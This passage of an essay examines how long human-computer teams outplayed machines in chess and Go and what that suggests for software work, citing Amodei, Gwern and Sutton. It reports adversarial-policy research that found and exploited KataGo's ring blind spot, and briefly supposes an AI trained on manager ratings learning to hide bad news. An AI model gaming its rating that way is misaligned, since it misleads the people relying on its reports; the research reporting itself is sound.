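A rise in draws accounts for the change. In the 24th final, the top four players alone won 19 games. In the entire 28th final, which began in 2013, only 17 games had a winner, and about 87.5% were drawn. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel warned of a "continuously rising percentage of drawn games" in *Correspondence Chess* (2015).

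The 32nd final, which ran from 2020 to October 2022, also had 17 decisive games, but one player, Steffen Bock, lost 13 of them, according to Edwards (2023), *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*. A contributor to the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* ran two or so of these losses through Stockfish and found that the final positions were level, so Bock may have withdrawn or run out of time. Without his games, 116 of the remaining 120 (97%) were draws. Four players tied for first place with two wins each, and Edwards won the title on a tie-break.

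Engines playing without human help draw about as often. The engine developer Larry Kaufman wrote in *correspondence chess in the age of NNUE* that the share of draws between strong engines with neural-network evaluation at long time limits is in the "high 90s", unless the organisers impose bad openings. In January 2021, another contributor to that discussion noted that draws had not become more common among correspondence players rated below about 1800, in reply to someone who thought those players used engines little or not at all. If that is right, engines caused the rise in draws at the top, and the people who guide them have done little to change it.

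### What the champions say they add

Ljubicic's ordinary chess rating never rose above 2230. Ten of the 17 players, counting Ljubicic and his 16 opponents, had ordinary ratings, and these averaged about 2120, according to the second part of Fischer's interview. They were strong club players, but their engines were rated more than a thousand points higher. Ljubicic said the person still mattered by choosing the opening and steering the engine towards some kinds of position and away from others.

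Ljubicic prepared separately for every opponent, sorting that person's earlier games by opening and looking for a weakness. He chose the opening for his win against Zdenek Straka in the 28th final this way. On move 30, the engines rated a rook move highest, but their scores didn't improve as they searched deeper. Ljubicic took this as a sign that White needed a different plan, so he brought his king into the game instead. He couldn't find a clear win after that and relied on the engines to calculate the rest.

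Ljubicic advised players to use only one or two engines. A person rated 2200 cannot judge which of several moves is best when each comes from an engine rated 3300, but can learn the mistakes one engine tends to make. He also recommended watching the search as it ran and using a command that forces the engine to look at the next-best move, because modern engines discard most lines very early.

Edwards describes a case of this kind from 2017, when he played Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion. On move 12, Edwards put a bishop on a square that let Lobanov trap one of Edwards's knights. Engines rejected the move even after days of analysis. When Edwards entered the line up to a bishop sacrifice four moves later, they rated his position as winning. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, so he knew to look for it. Anand, the former world champion, reached the same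 position soon afterwards and played a different move.

This is good evidence that a person could find a move that engines of the time missed, but weaker evidence about why Edwards won tournaments. He denies that his hardware, two servers that together examine nearly 100 million positions per second, brought him the title. But he says a lack of powerful computers explains the Russian team's poor result in the correspondence Olympiad and, in part, his own win over Lobanov.

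In a second article, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards places the Lobanov game in an earlier period, when he could still win by out-researching his opponents. He writes that this ended when engines with neural networks took over. One of his two wins in the final was due to a clerical error. The main game he presents from that event is a draw with Sergey Osipov, in which he tried to make Osipov advance a pawn step by step into a losing position. After 37 moves of manoeuvring, he had forced one step. Forcing the next would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the game would have been drawn under the fifty-move rule first. The Spectator reports that he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game of the championship and failed.

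Edwards still thinks people can outplay engines in long games with fixed pawns, a claim he repeats on the podcast *Back in America*. The Osipov game fits that view, but Edwards didn't win it, so the result doesn't show whether his plan was better than what an engine would have done by itself.

### Why draws hide any human contribution

Better moves may not affect the score if the game still ends in a draw. A person might find a plan that makes the defence much harder, but an opponent with a good engine and several weeks to think will usually find the defence anyway. Both players then get half a point, as they would have if neither had contributed anything.

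Even a real advantage would be very hard to detect. Suppose that teams played lone engines, that 97% of the games were drawn, and that the teams won two-thirds of the rest. Their average score would be

0.97 × ½ + 0.03 × ⅔ = 0.505

which corresponds to three or four rating points. It would take about 1,200 games to distinguish this from an even score at the usual level of statistical confidence. That is as many as in nine world championship finals, and the 32nd alone lasted over two years.

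Correspondence tournaments don't supply even that comparison, because the entrants are people and nearly all the top ones use engines. If each player's judgement adds the same amount, its effect won't show in the results. Edwards calls it a fantasy that someone could hold the best players to draws by running Stockfish on a laptop, and challenges anyone who believes it to prove it. The right test of his claim would be to enter an unattended engine in a strong event. Without that test, there is no measure of how well an engine plays alone in correspondence chess, and any finding of synergy requires one.

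The draws matter because if an engine playing alone almost never makes a losing error, a person can gain very little by overriding it. With g at 0.002 of a point instead of 0.02, and l still at 0.05, the person would have to be right in 96% of overrides to break even. A person who checks everything carefully in correspondence chess can therefore avoid doing harm but still have almost no chance to help.

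Players have proposed ways to produce more winners. Nickel wanted to give ¾ of a point to a player who stalemates the opponent or finishes with an extra minor piece against a bare king. Ljubicic objected that this would no longer be true chess, and thought players should accept that they were close to solving the game. The ICCF discussed a new tie-break in 2023 and has tried a tournament with preset openings. *ICCF tries to value draws*, a forum thread started by Jouni Uski, compares these to the unbalanced openings used in computer championships. Readers of ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* were still arguing about such rules in November 2025. Preset openings make decisive games more likely, so they could help to measure the human contribution, but only if some entrants were engines playing alone.

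### Simulated teams

Researchers can avoid the problem of draws by simulating teams and giving them an opponent of about their own strength. David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein did this in *Modeling the Centaur*. A version of Maia rated about 1900, a neural network trained to predict the moves people make, stood in for the person. Its partner was Leela, a network that had learned only by playing against itself. Each network chose a move without searching ahead, and when their choices differed, a separate program called the selector picked one of the two.

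Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, playing each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. In the main experiment, Shoresh and Loewenstein used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia and limited Stockfish to a one-ply search. The scores are points per game.

| Who chose the move | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Team, with a stronger Stockfish as selector | 0.48 to 0.50 |
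| Team, with a learned selector | 0.54 |
| Team, with a near-perfect selector | 0.80 |

The near-perfect selector played out the game against the actual opponent after each of the two proposed moves, then chose the move that led to the better result. With this selector, a team of two weak players scored twice as much as the better player did alone. The learned selector could not play out the game, and it used only the position, not the two proposed moves. It learned from the results of earlier games which partner's move to choose. With it, the team scored about 0.14 of a point more per game than Maia did alone.

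The learned selector judged moves better than Stockfish did, even though Stockfish at its deepest setting would have scored 0.94 if it had chosen moves freely. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a strong judge picks moves that would be good if it played the rest of the game itself, but the team has to follow them with weaker play. This agrees with Ljubicic's advice to get to know one engine well, and may help explain how club players with a lot of practice could succeed as centaurs.

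The results were less encouraging when the partners were unequal. Shoresh and Loewenstein kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger versions, raising Stockfish's level to match. With the smallest gap, the learned selector still slightly outperformed Leela alone. With the larger gaps, neither it nor the Stockfish judge improved on Leela. The near-perfect selector still produced a considerable gain, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Some of Maia's moves were valuable, but they were too rare for the other selectors to identify.

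Only the unequal teams resemble a person working with a modern engine, and their gain was only potential. The near-perfect selector knew exactly how the opponent would reply, which no player can know. Some of its advantage may also have come from having two moves to choose between, and a second engine might have worked as well as an imitation of a person. Shoresh and Loewenstein didn't test real people, who, unlike Maia in this set-up, calculate ahead and learn from their partners. They also didn't find a simple rule for when to trust the human-like player. No single feature of the position, such as the pawn structure or the number of pieces left, explained much of the learned selector's choices, and a selector that only added up such features ended up picking the same partner every time.

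### A moving boundary

If choosing moves is no longer a useful job for the person, other jobs may remain. In a September 2026 review, Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between decisions that a person and a machine make better together and decisions that the stronger of the two makes at least as well alone. The boundary moves as either partner improves, and depends on how they divide the work and who has the final say. A contribution that once helped can become useless or harmful while a new one appears elsewhere. On this view, the person's useful role in centaur chess kept changing, so calling its history a success or a failure for human-machine teamwork would be too simple.

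Correspondence chess partly supports this. Ljubicic put much of his effort into choosing openings and learning how his engines behaved, and Edwards now trains his own neural networks on games by top players. Both spend their time on work that supports the choice of a move. But this new work may be worth less than the old, and Edwards's two wins in 16 games suggest that in chess it is.

By itself, the idea of a moving boundary also doesn't predict whether a person will remain useful. If the person is still useful, the boundary has moved, and if not, it has moved further. Ciancarini and Pareschi developed this interpretation after classifying the studies and haven't tested it against them. It is most useful as a reason to ask which decisions a person is making, since a person's usefulness in choosing individual moves may differ from their usefulness in choosing an opening or engine.

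### How long the centaur period lasted

Published estimates of how long human-computer teams outplayed computers alone range from a few years to more than twenty. Collins, in *A New Useless Class?*, quotes an account in which teams stayed ahead for "several years" after 1997. Coey dates the end of the advantage to around 2014, and Gwern's "barely a decade" gives a similar date if counted from the first freestyle tournament in 2005. Nastasio (2018), in *Talking modern correspondence chess*, still considered the centaur (a human-computer team) the strongest player in the world in June 2018, and *Software's Centaur Era* describes the advantage as lasting decades.

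These estimates differ partly because they refer to different kinds of chess. For games of an hour or two, the evidence suggests that teams had an advantage over engines playing alone for about ten years. Nobody compared the two before 2005, so an earlier start is plausible but undocumented. Teams did well against lone engines until 2008, but by late 2013 experienced players doubted that people were adding anything. No tournament or experiment shows exactly when the advantage disappeared, so 2014 is an estimate.

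In correspondence chess, human-computer teams arguably stayed stronger than engines alone for slightly more than twenty years, counting from the León match of 1998. Edwards found a winning move that engines missed in 2017, and he says the decisive change came only with neural-network engines, a few years later. This is the only estimate that comes close to supporting the word "decades". However, it relies on champions' accounts of their own games and on the assumption that finding such moves made the team stronger than an unattended engine.

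People seem to have remained useful for more years in games that gave players more time. Cowen wrote in 2013 that people had for some time added nothing in games lasting thirty or sixty seconds.

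## The case that people will drop out of other skilled work too

### The centaur as a model for work

People who expect humans to drop out of skilled work are usually arguing against an earlier, more hopeful lesson drawn from chess. Its best-known advocates were Tyler Cowen and Kasparov. Cowen's *Average Is Over* (2013) treated freestyle chess as a preview of the job market, where people who worked well with intelligent machines would prosper even if they were not experts. One of his examples was Anson Williams, a freestyle winner in 2007, whose team won 23 games, drew 27 and lost one over four tournaments. Kasparov took a similar lesson from ZackS's win in 2005 and applied it well beyond chess in *Deep Thinking* (2017).

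The essay *How To Become A Centaur* attributes some of the fear of AI to people picturing it as a chess opponent, whose gain must be a person's loss. It offers Kasparov's 1998 experiment as a better picture, and advises people to learn to direct the machine instead of competing with it.

That was sensible advice for a chess player in 2005, but it didn't estimate how long it would stay sensible. In the year his book came out, Cowen already reported that the teams might have lost their advantage. According to an unsigned web page, *Chess AI Implications Other Fields*, he had an explanation by February 2024. He said that the person's job had been to choose between engines that disagreed, and that programs took over that job by switching to another approach when one stopped working.

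A simpler explanation is that engines made fewer mistakes, so there was less to gain from choosing between them. If Cowen is right, though, chess players lost the job of coordinating several engines, which is a worse sign for other work because many people now hope to keep a job coordinating several AI systems.

### Gwern's argument and the record in Go

Gwern made the pessimistic case in 2018, in the comment that avturchin reposted. He accused Cowen and Kasparov of fostering complacency. He argued that engines were always going to keep improving, so the centaur could only be a stage on the way to a machine that plays better alone, never a "new stable paradigm". After that stage, the person is a "net liability". He thought the stage would have been even shorter in chess if researchers had worked seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue.

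In the headline of a post, avturchin claimed that any useful human-machine combination has "no chance" of lasting more than ten years. Gwern himself concluded only that chess and Go were "not very comforting precedents".

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Gwern wrote that Go's centaur stage, when a human and a program together could beat the program alone, lasted a year at most. The main events began with AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind.

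| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo plays Lee Sedol, a former world champion | AlphaGo wins 4–1 |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Master, a stronger version, plays top professionals online | Master wins 60–0 |
| May 2017 | Master plays Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world | Master wins 3–0 |
| October 2017 | DeepMind reports on AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games | Zero beats the 2016 version 100–0 and Master 89–11 |

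Lee won his one game because AlphaGo badly misjudged the position after one of his moves. Gwern granted that a champion who could spot such errors might have helped the 2016 program. Master appeared less than ten months after Lee's win and beat Ke Jie fourteen months after it, so "a year at best" is a fair estimate of how long a champion could have been useful.

However, nobody measured whether a team was ever better than AlphaGo alone. At the event where Ke Jie played, two professionals each partnered a copy of AlphaGo, taking alternate moves, but the two teams played each other, as in León. Go may never have had a centaur stage, which would make the precedent even less favorable to Cowen and Kasparov.

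A Go match in July 2026 gives some idea of the present gap between the best human and the best programs. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo, a leading open-source program, with a head start of two stones. He lost the first game but won the second by 4½ points after nearly five hours. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, called him the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. 권 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, reported that he won the deciding game by 11½ points. The gap may be smaller than many people assumed, but winning with a head start doesn't show that Shin could improve KataGo's moves in an even game.

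### Amodei's forecast for software

Dario Amodei expects machines to surpass human-computer teams in software engineering, as they did in chess. In a New York Times podcast interview in February 2026, he recalled that 15 to 20 years earlier a person checking a program's chess moves could beat any person or program playing alone, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*. That puts the teams' best years between 2006 and 2011, which roughly fits the tournament record.

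He also thinks that demand for engineers may rise during the centaur phase, although he expects it to fall later. He explains his reasoning in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei describes a series of thresholds. AI models first write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them. Next they do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos, and then all of today's tasks. Engineers could still move to higher-level work, such as managing the models. The last threshold is a 90% fall in demand for engineers, which he thinks will happen. He complains that people mistook his forecast about lines of code for a forecast about jobs, though he considers the two "worlds apart".

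Demand for engineers could rise and then collapse. Suppose 100 engineers do all the work at the start. The number needed later is 100 multiplied by the factor by which demand for software has grown, then multiplied by the share of the work left to people.

| Demand for software | Share left to people | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times the starting level | 100% | 100 |
| 3 times | 50% | 150 |
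| 10 times | 10% | 100 |
| 10 times | 1% | 10 |

In the second row, cheaper software has created more work than has been automated. In the last row, demand has stopped growing but the machines have kept improving.

Amodei sounded more hopeful on 5 May 2026, when he spoke beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event in New York. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal by making coal power cheaper. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, sees this as a change of message and suggests that Amodei had either changed his mind or found optimism more politically useful.

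This looks more like a change of emphasis. Amodei had already described in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), how farm workers became more productive while machines did most of the work, and how farm employment fell steeply once machines did nearly all of it. His remark in May describes the earlier part of that process, which is the third row of the table. At the same event, he also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

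Anthropic's shortest-term forecasts have less support. In January 2026 Amodei said models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within six to twelve months (Small, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*). In February the creator of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, suggested that the job title could disappear by the end of the year (Munis, 2026, *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’*). Companies were still employing software engineers in early December. That counts against the forecast about the title, but much less against Amodei's, because engineers could move on to other tasks while models do most of their present ones.

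### The argument in steps

Gwern and Amodei rely on much the same argument, which can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. When a machine first becomes good at a skilled job, a person working with it may do better than either alone.
2. The machine keeps improving, much faster than people do.
3. The machine will come to exceed people on every part of the job.
4. Once it does, a person who changes its work will usually make it worse, and a person who leaves it alone adds nothing.

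Therefore, the period in which people improve the result is temporary.

The argument depends most on the third premise. If people remain better at even one necessary part of the job, they can still improve the result. A machine that is better on average may still make mistakes that a weaker partner would catch, so "every part of the job" has to include noticing the machine's own errors.

Chess supports this premise better than short accounts of its history usually suggest. Centaur players in 2005 prepared openings, compared engines, directed the search and recognised positions that engines misjudged. In games of an hour or two, engines eventually made all of this unnecessary. Players may also have come to add less because they learned from engines. *Philosophical Implications AI Chess* quotes Kasparov's remark from 2010 that people were starting to play more like computers. A player who learns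 from engines gets stronger, but may also come to share their blind spots.

But everything a centaur player did was aimed at the result of the game, which the rules defined exactly. Developers could test changes to a chess program over thousands of games and keep the ones that won more. In other jobs, success is often slower to appear and harder to measure.

Amodei gives two reasons to expect the premise to hold anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he argues that AI is gaining most human mental abilities at once, so it will also be good at the new tasks that people might move to. He also says that after each release, developers find out what the model does badly, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them. He says they deal with nearly every such weakness quickly, often within months. For example, they soon fixed the badly drawn hands in the output of image generators,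 which people had thought were a permanent flaw.

Anthropic's history fits the pattern so far. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff first copied short snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files, and now use agents that hand hours of work to other agents. The company also says that no AI system can yet design and build its successor alone, and that this outcome is not inevitable. Anthropic sells these systems, so it has a commercial interest in reporting such progress, but that interest is unlikely to lead it to stress that people remain involved.

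### Whether closed games generalise

The most common objection is that chess and Go have fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike most jobs. Gwern replies that Cowen and Kasparov generalised from chess to other work first. This works as a reply to them, but not to someone who never accepted the analogy.

Amodei has a better reply, because his forecast doesn't need the analogy. It depends on whether language models carry what they learn from one kind of task to another. He told Patel that GPT-1, a language model from 2018, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and could do things nobody had taught it. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. Amodei expects the same from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives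 a reward for success. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks.

Amodei was very confident about tasks whose results a computer can check, but less so about planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Patel suggested that this distinction shouldn't matter so much if the models really generalised. Amodei answered that they already transfer skills from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and that he was only less certain the transfer would be complete. He gave a 90% chance that AI would amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expected models to handle coding from start to finish within one or two years.

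Patel also doubted that software engineering is entirely checkable, since an engineer may have to write about where a product should go. Amodei replied that this was the company's job, not the engineer's. He thus defended the forecast about engineers by defining their job more narrowly, but someone else would still have to do the part that can't be checked. The third premise is therefore better supported for writing and testing code than for deciding what the code should do.

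### Strong Go programs with a blind spot

Another objection comes from Go research that Gwern could not have known about in 2018. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position to learn how it would respond.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and trained another attacker, which found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. The attacker won 72% of games even when KataGo searched ten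 million positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best professionals.

Amateurs could easily beat the attackers, even though the attackers beat KataGo, a program that defeats professionals. People could also learn the ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. According to the project's web page *Vision transformer*, five other strong Go programs had the same weakness.

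This directly challenges the third premise, because an amateur could see something that a superhuman program missed. A person who recognised the ring and overrode KataGo in time could plausibly turn a nearly certain loss into a win.

One reply is that developers will fix such flaws once they know about them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of doing so in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first came from KataGo's developer, who had been adding examples of the ring attack to its training since December 2022. For the second, they put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program then trained against that attacker. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

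The first two defences worked well against the attacks the programs had trained on. The researchers then trained new attackers. The results below come from Tseng and colleagues and two of the project's web pages, *Adversarial policies in Go* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defences | 4,096 | 97% |
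| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, another attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| After nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search often helped. But some attackers still won about half their games against a program searching 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. People find these versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one version to the next.

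The vision transformer did no better, losing 78% of games to a new attacker, according to Scientific American. That program was slightly below superhuman strength, so its losses are weaker evidence about superhuman systems, but they make it unlikely that KataGo's type of network caused the flaw. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent that exposes the flaw.

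These results fit badly with Amodei's claim that developers usually fix weaknesses within months. KataGo's developer had known about this weakness for well over a year when the May 2024 version lost because of it. He had devoted less than 1% of the training games to it, so a larger effort might have done more. But Tseng and colleagues devoted 18% of the games in their nine rounds to it and still didn't remove it.

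The better reply for Gwern's side is that the flaw hardly matters in ordinary play, because almost no one builds such a ring unless they are trying to exploit it. Against normal opponents, a person who kept interrupting KataGo to look for rings would probably do more harm than good. The objection therefore matters more in work where someone is trying to make the machine fail. Software has many such attackers, so a rare flaw in a coding agent's work could do serious harm even if the agent is better than any programmer on average. A person would help only by spotting a flaw the agent misses, and flaws in a large program are seldom as easy to recognise as a ring of stones.

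## The bitter lesson and what it says about human input

Anyone who forecasts that machines will exceed people at every part of a job needs a reason to think that human expertise will stop mattering. People often cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton (2019), a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and chess was his first example. But he was advising researchers on how to build AI, and a conclusion about who should do a job requires further argument.

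### How the argument runs

Sutton argues that researchers tend to design programs for the computers they have, even though the cost of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. On a given computer, adding human knowledge of the subject is one of the few ways to improve a program. But within a few years, much faster computers are available, and programs that can use the extra speed overtake those that can't.

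In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), a podcast interview, Sutton used a doubling every 18 months as his rule of thumb. At that rate, after t years the same money buys

2^(t/1.5)

times as much computation, which is 4 times as much after three years and about 100 times after ten. Suppose that expert knowledge makes a program play as well as a plain one with ten times the computation. If the expert program gains nothing from faster computers, the plain one catches up in five years. But if both gain equally, the expert program stays ahead for good.

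The argument therefore also depends on the claim that built-in knowledge makes it harder to use more computation. Sutton says that researchers who encode knowledge have less time for general methods and become attached to their approach, and that the knowledge complicates the program. He accepts that the two approaches don't have to conflict, but says that in practice they usually have.

He thinks two kinds of method can use almost unlimited computation: search, which examines more possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a program's settings using more examples or practice. He supports this with four cases.

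| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep search on special hardware |
| Go | Human knowledge intended to reduce the need for search | Search combined with learning from self-play |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models, then neural networks |
| Computer vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed image features | Neural networks that learn their own features |

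Sutton says that in each case human knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers who supplied it. Then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from the approach they had resisted, which is why he calls the lesson bitter.

Four cases that Sutton picked himself can't establish a general law. The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen points out that nobody uses neural networks to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that better algorithms based on human understanding have done far more than faster computers to improve the factoring of large numbers. He also complains that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. That vagueness is a serious problem for anyone choosing a career, because the lesson could be true even if a person stayed useful for forty years. Sutton himself has become modest about the lesson's reach, telling Patel in the interview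 *Richard Sutton* (2025) that it described one seventy-year period and might not apply to the next.

### Chess programs with and without human knowledge

Deep Blue fits Sutton's argument less neatly than his essay suggests. It searched very fast, but it also scored positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. Nielsen describes one that applied to rooks, which are usually worth less when a pawn blocks their path up the board. If the pawn could capture an enemy pawn, and so might move out of the way, Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value it would have had on a clear path. Its programmers thought this rule was critical in the second game against Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue relied more on search than its rivals did, which was Sutton's point, but it won using a great deal of the knowledge he advises against building in.

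AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a much better example. It started with the rules of chess and no human games, opening books or piece values. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The network's settings start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. To choose a move, the program searches ahead, mostly through moves the network rates highly, and uses the network's estimates to evaluate the positions it reaches. The search usually produces better move probabilities than the network does alone, because it takes into account the positions that follow.

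The program plays a game against itself this way and then uses the game to train the network. For each position, training tries to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

Here z is the actual result of the game, v is the network's estimate of it, pₐ is the probability the network gave to move a, and πₐ is the share of the search that went to that move. The squared part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the rest is smallest when its probabilities match the shares from the search. The full formula also has a small term that keeps the settings from growing too large. A better network improves the search, which then provides better training for the network. The program learns only from its own play and the result of each game under the rules.

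This required a huge amount of computation. Nielsen guesses that if someone had tried AlphaZero's method in 1997, Deep Blue would have crushed it.

Stockfish combined the two approaches. Until 2020 it scored positions using rules that people had written and tuned. Its developers then added a small neural network trained on a very large number of positions that engines had already evaluated. Because a move changes only a few squares, the network is designed so that the program can reuse most of its calculation from the previous position. Speed matters because the search has to score so many positions. If each extra ply triples the work, a network that takes a hundred times as long per position makes the search about four plies shallower in the same amount of time.

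In *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025), the technology writer Drew Breunig uses Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton. He notes that Stockfish's network was hundreds of times smaller than the best one for Leela, an engine that follows AlphaZero's method, yet Stockfish overtook Leela and can run on a phone. He says the developers took the technique from Leela, but the network's design came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

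Part of this history fits the lesson well, since a learned evaluation replaced one that experts had spent years refining. Stockfish's search fits less well, because people had worked out which moves it could safely skip and which deserved a deeper look, and that work was still valuable after Stockfish adopted the network. Breunig goes too far when he says the developers "utterly rejected" scaling, because Stockfish still wins by examining an enormous number of positions. Their engineering lasted because it helped the program use its computation better, and the expert program in the arithmetic above stays ahead under the same condition.

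Theory also gives a reason to expect specialised programs to survive. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that a system that devotes limited resources to a few tasks will tend to beat one that spreads them over many. Even so, Stockfish's human-designed search gives a person no more of a role during the game than AlphaZero's self-taught play does.

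### Three claims that share a name

People use "the bitter lesson" for at least three pieces of advice:

1. Don't build human knowledge into an AI system.
2. Don't prescribe the steps by which it does a task.
3. Don't keep a person in the process once it is working.

In his essay, Sutton argues only against building human knowledge into programs. All four of his cases are about how researchers designed programs, and he doesn't discuss who should use them or check the results. When one of his hosts at Sequoia Capital asked whether people would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all."

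The amount of human knowledge built into a machine is a poor guide to whether it needs a human partner. People specified every step a pocket calculator takes, yet nobody has to supervise its arithmetic. KataGo learned Go mainly by playing itself, but it missed the ring attack, which an amateur could recognise.

Sutton's advice about design leads to the advice about steps only if there is a measure of success that is easy to apply and correct. Without one, a system that tries its own methods can't tell which of them work. Sutton makes much the same point about discovery in a speech covered in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He says a system must produce different options, evaluate them and keep the good ones. A person can evaluate them, for example by picking the best of several generated images, or the system can check them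 against a clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs correctly.

The measure has to be quick to apply because learning by trial and error takes many attempts. Suppose a system needs a million graded attempts to learn a task. A chess program can grade a million games with very little computation. If an expert needs 15 minutes to grade each attempt, grading them all takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

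More computation can worsen the problems caused by an incorrect measure of success. If a company trains an AI to write sales reports that managers rate highly, and managers prefer good news, the AI may learn to leave out bad news. A better learner will discover sooner that leaving it out raises the ratings.

Even a good measure doesn't justify removing the person. A system could find its own way of writing a report and still make occasional mistakes that an editor would catch. Before removing the editor, the company would have to know that such mistakes are rare or harmless, or that the editor's changes do more harm than good. Chess engines eventually met that condition, but players established this from game results, years after AI researchers had given up on winning by encoding human chess knowledge.

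### From chess programs to company processes

The best-known attempt to apply Sutton's lesson to ordinary work is *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. It begins with a study by Ruthanne Huising of teams that mapped how their own companies worked. The teams found duplicated work, unofficial shortcuts and whole processes whose output nobody used. One chief executive looked at the finished map and put his head on the table. The "garbage can" in the title refers to an old theory that problems, solutions and decision-makers in organisations often meet more or less by chance.

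Mollick suggests that a company may not need to sort out such a mess before automating it, as is usually advised. If the company can define a good sales report and provide enough examples, it could train an AI to produce one and let the AI find its own route through the organisation.

Mollick illustrates this with two AI agents. The makers of Manus had written it hundreds of lines of instructions, including how to make a to-do list before starting work. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT agent mainly by rewarding good final results. Mollick asked each agent to chart the ratings of the best grandmaster and the best chess computer over time. Both produced a usable chart. ChatGPT agent found more credible sources for the strength of Deep Blue, which was never officially rated. Its Excel version also worked, while Manus's contained errors.

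One request can't show which approach is better, and Mollick didn't claim to know. He expected ChatGPT agent to improve faster, because OpenAI could add computation and examples while the makers of Manus had to keep rewriting instructions. The two approaches also overlap. Manus ran on Anthropic's model Claude, so it too depended on large-scale training, and its makers could delete their instructions whenever a better model made them unnecessary.

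Mollick's argument is about prescribing steps. If he is right, companies can stop mapping their processes, but somebody still has to recognise a good report, which he says is the part that matters. He also allows that organisations may be too messy for the method to work.

In October 2025 he also argued that a business that sells an output, such as a finished report, is exposed to a general model that can produce the same thing (Insight Partners, *The jagged frontier of generative AI*, 2026). He saw more hope for a business whose value lies in the process, such as the conversations people have while they write the report.

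This distinction is useful, but a valuable process may just have an output that nobody wrote down. When department heads spend a week arguing over a budget, they produce a spreadsheet and also some agreement about what the company will do. An AI trained only on good spreadsheets would produce the spreadsheet without the agreement. If the agreement matters, the company has measured the wrong thing. A process is safer from automation when people want to take part for its own sake, or when they would only accept a decision they had helped make.

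### Limits of goals, data and cost

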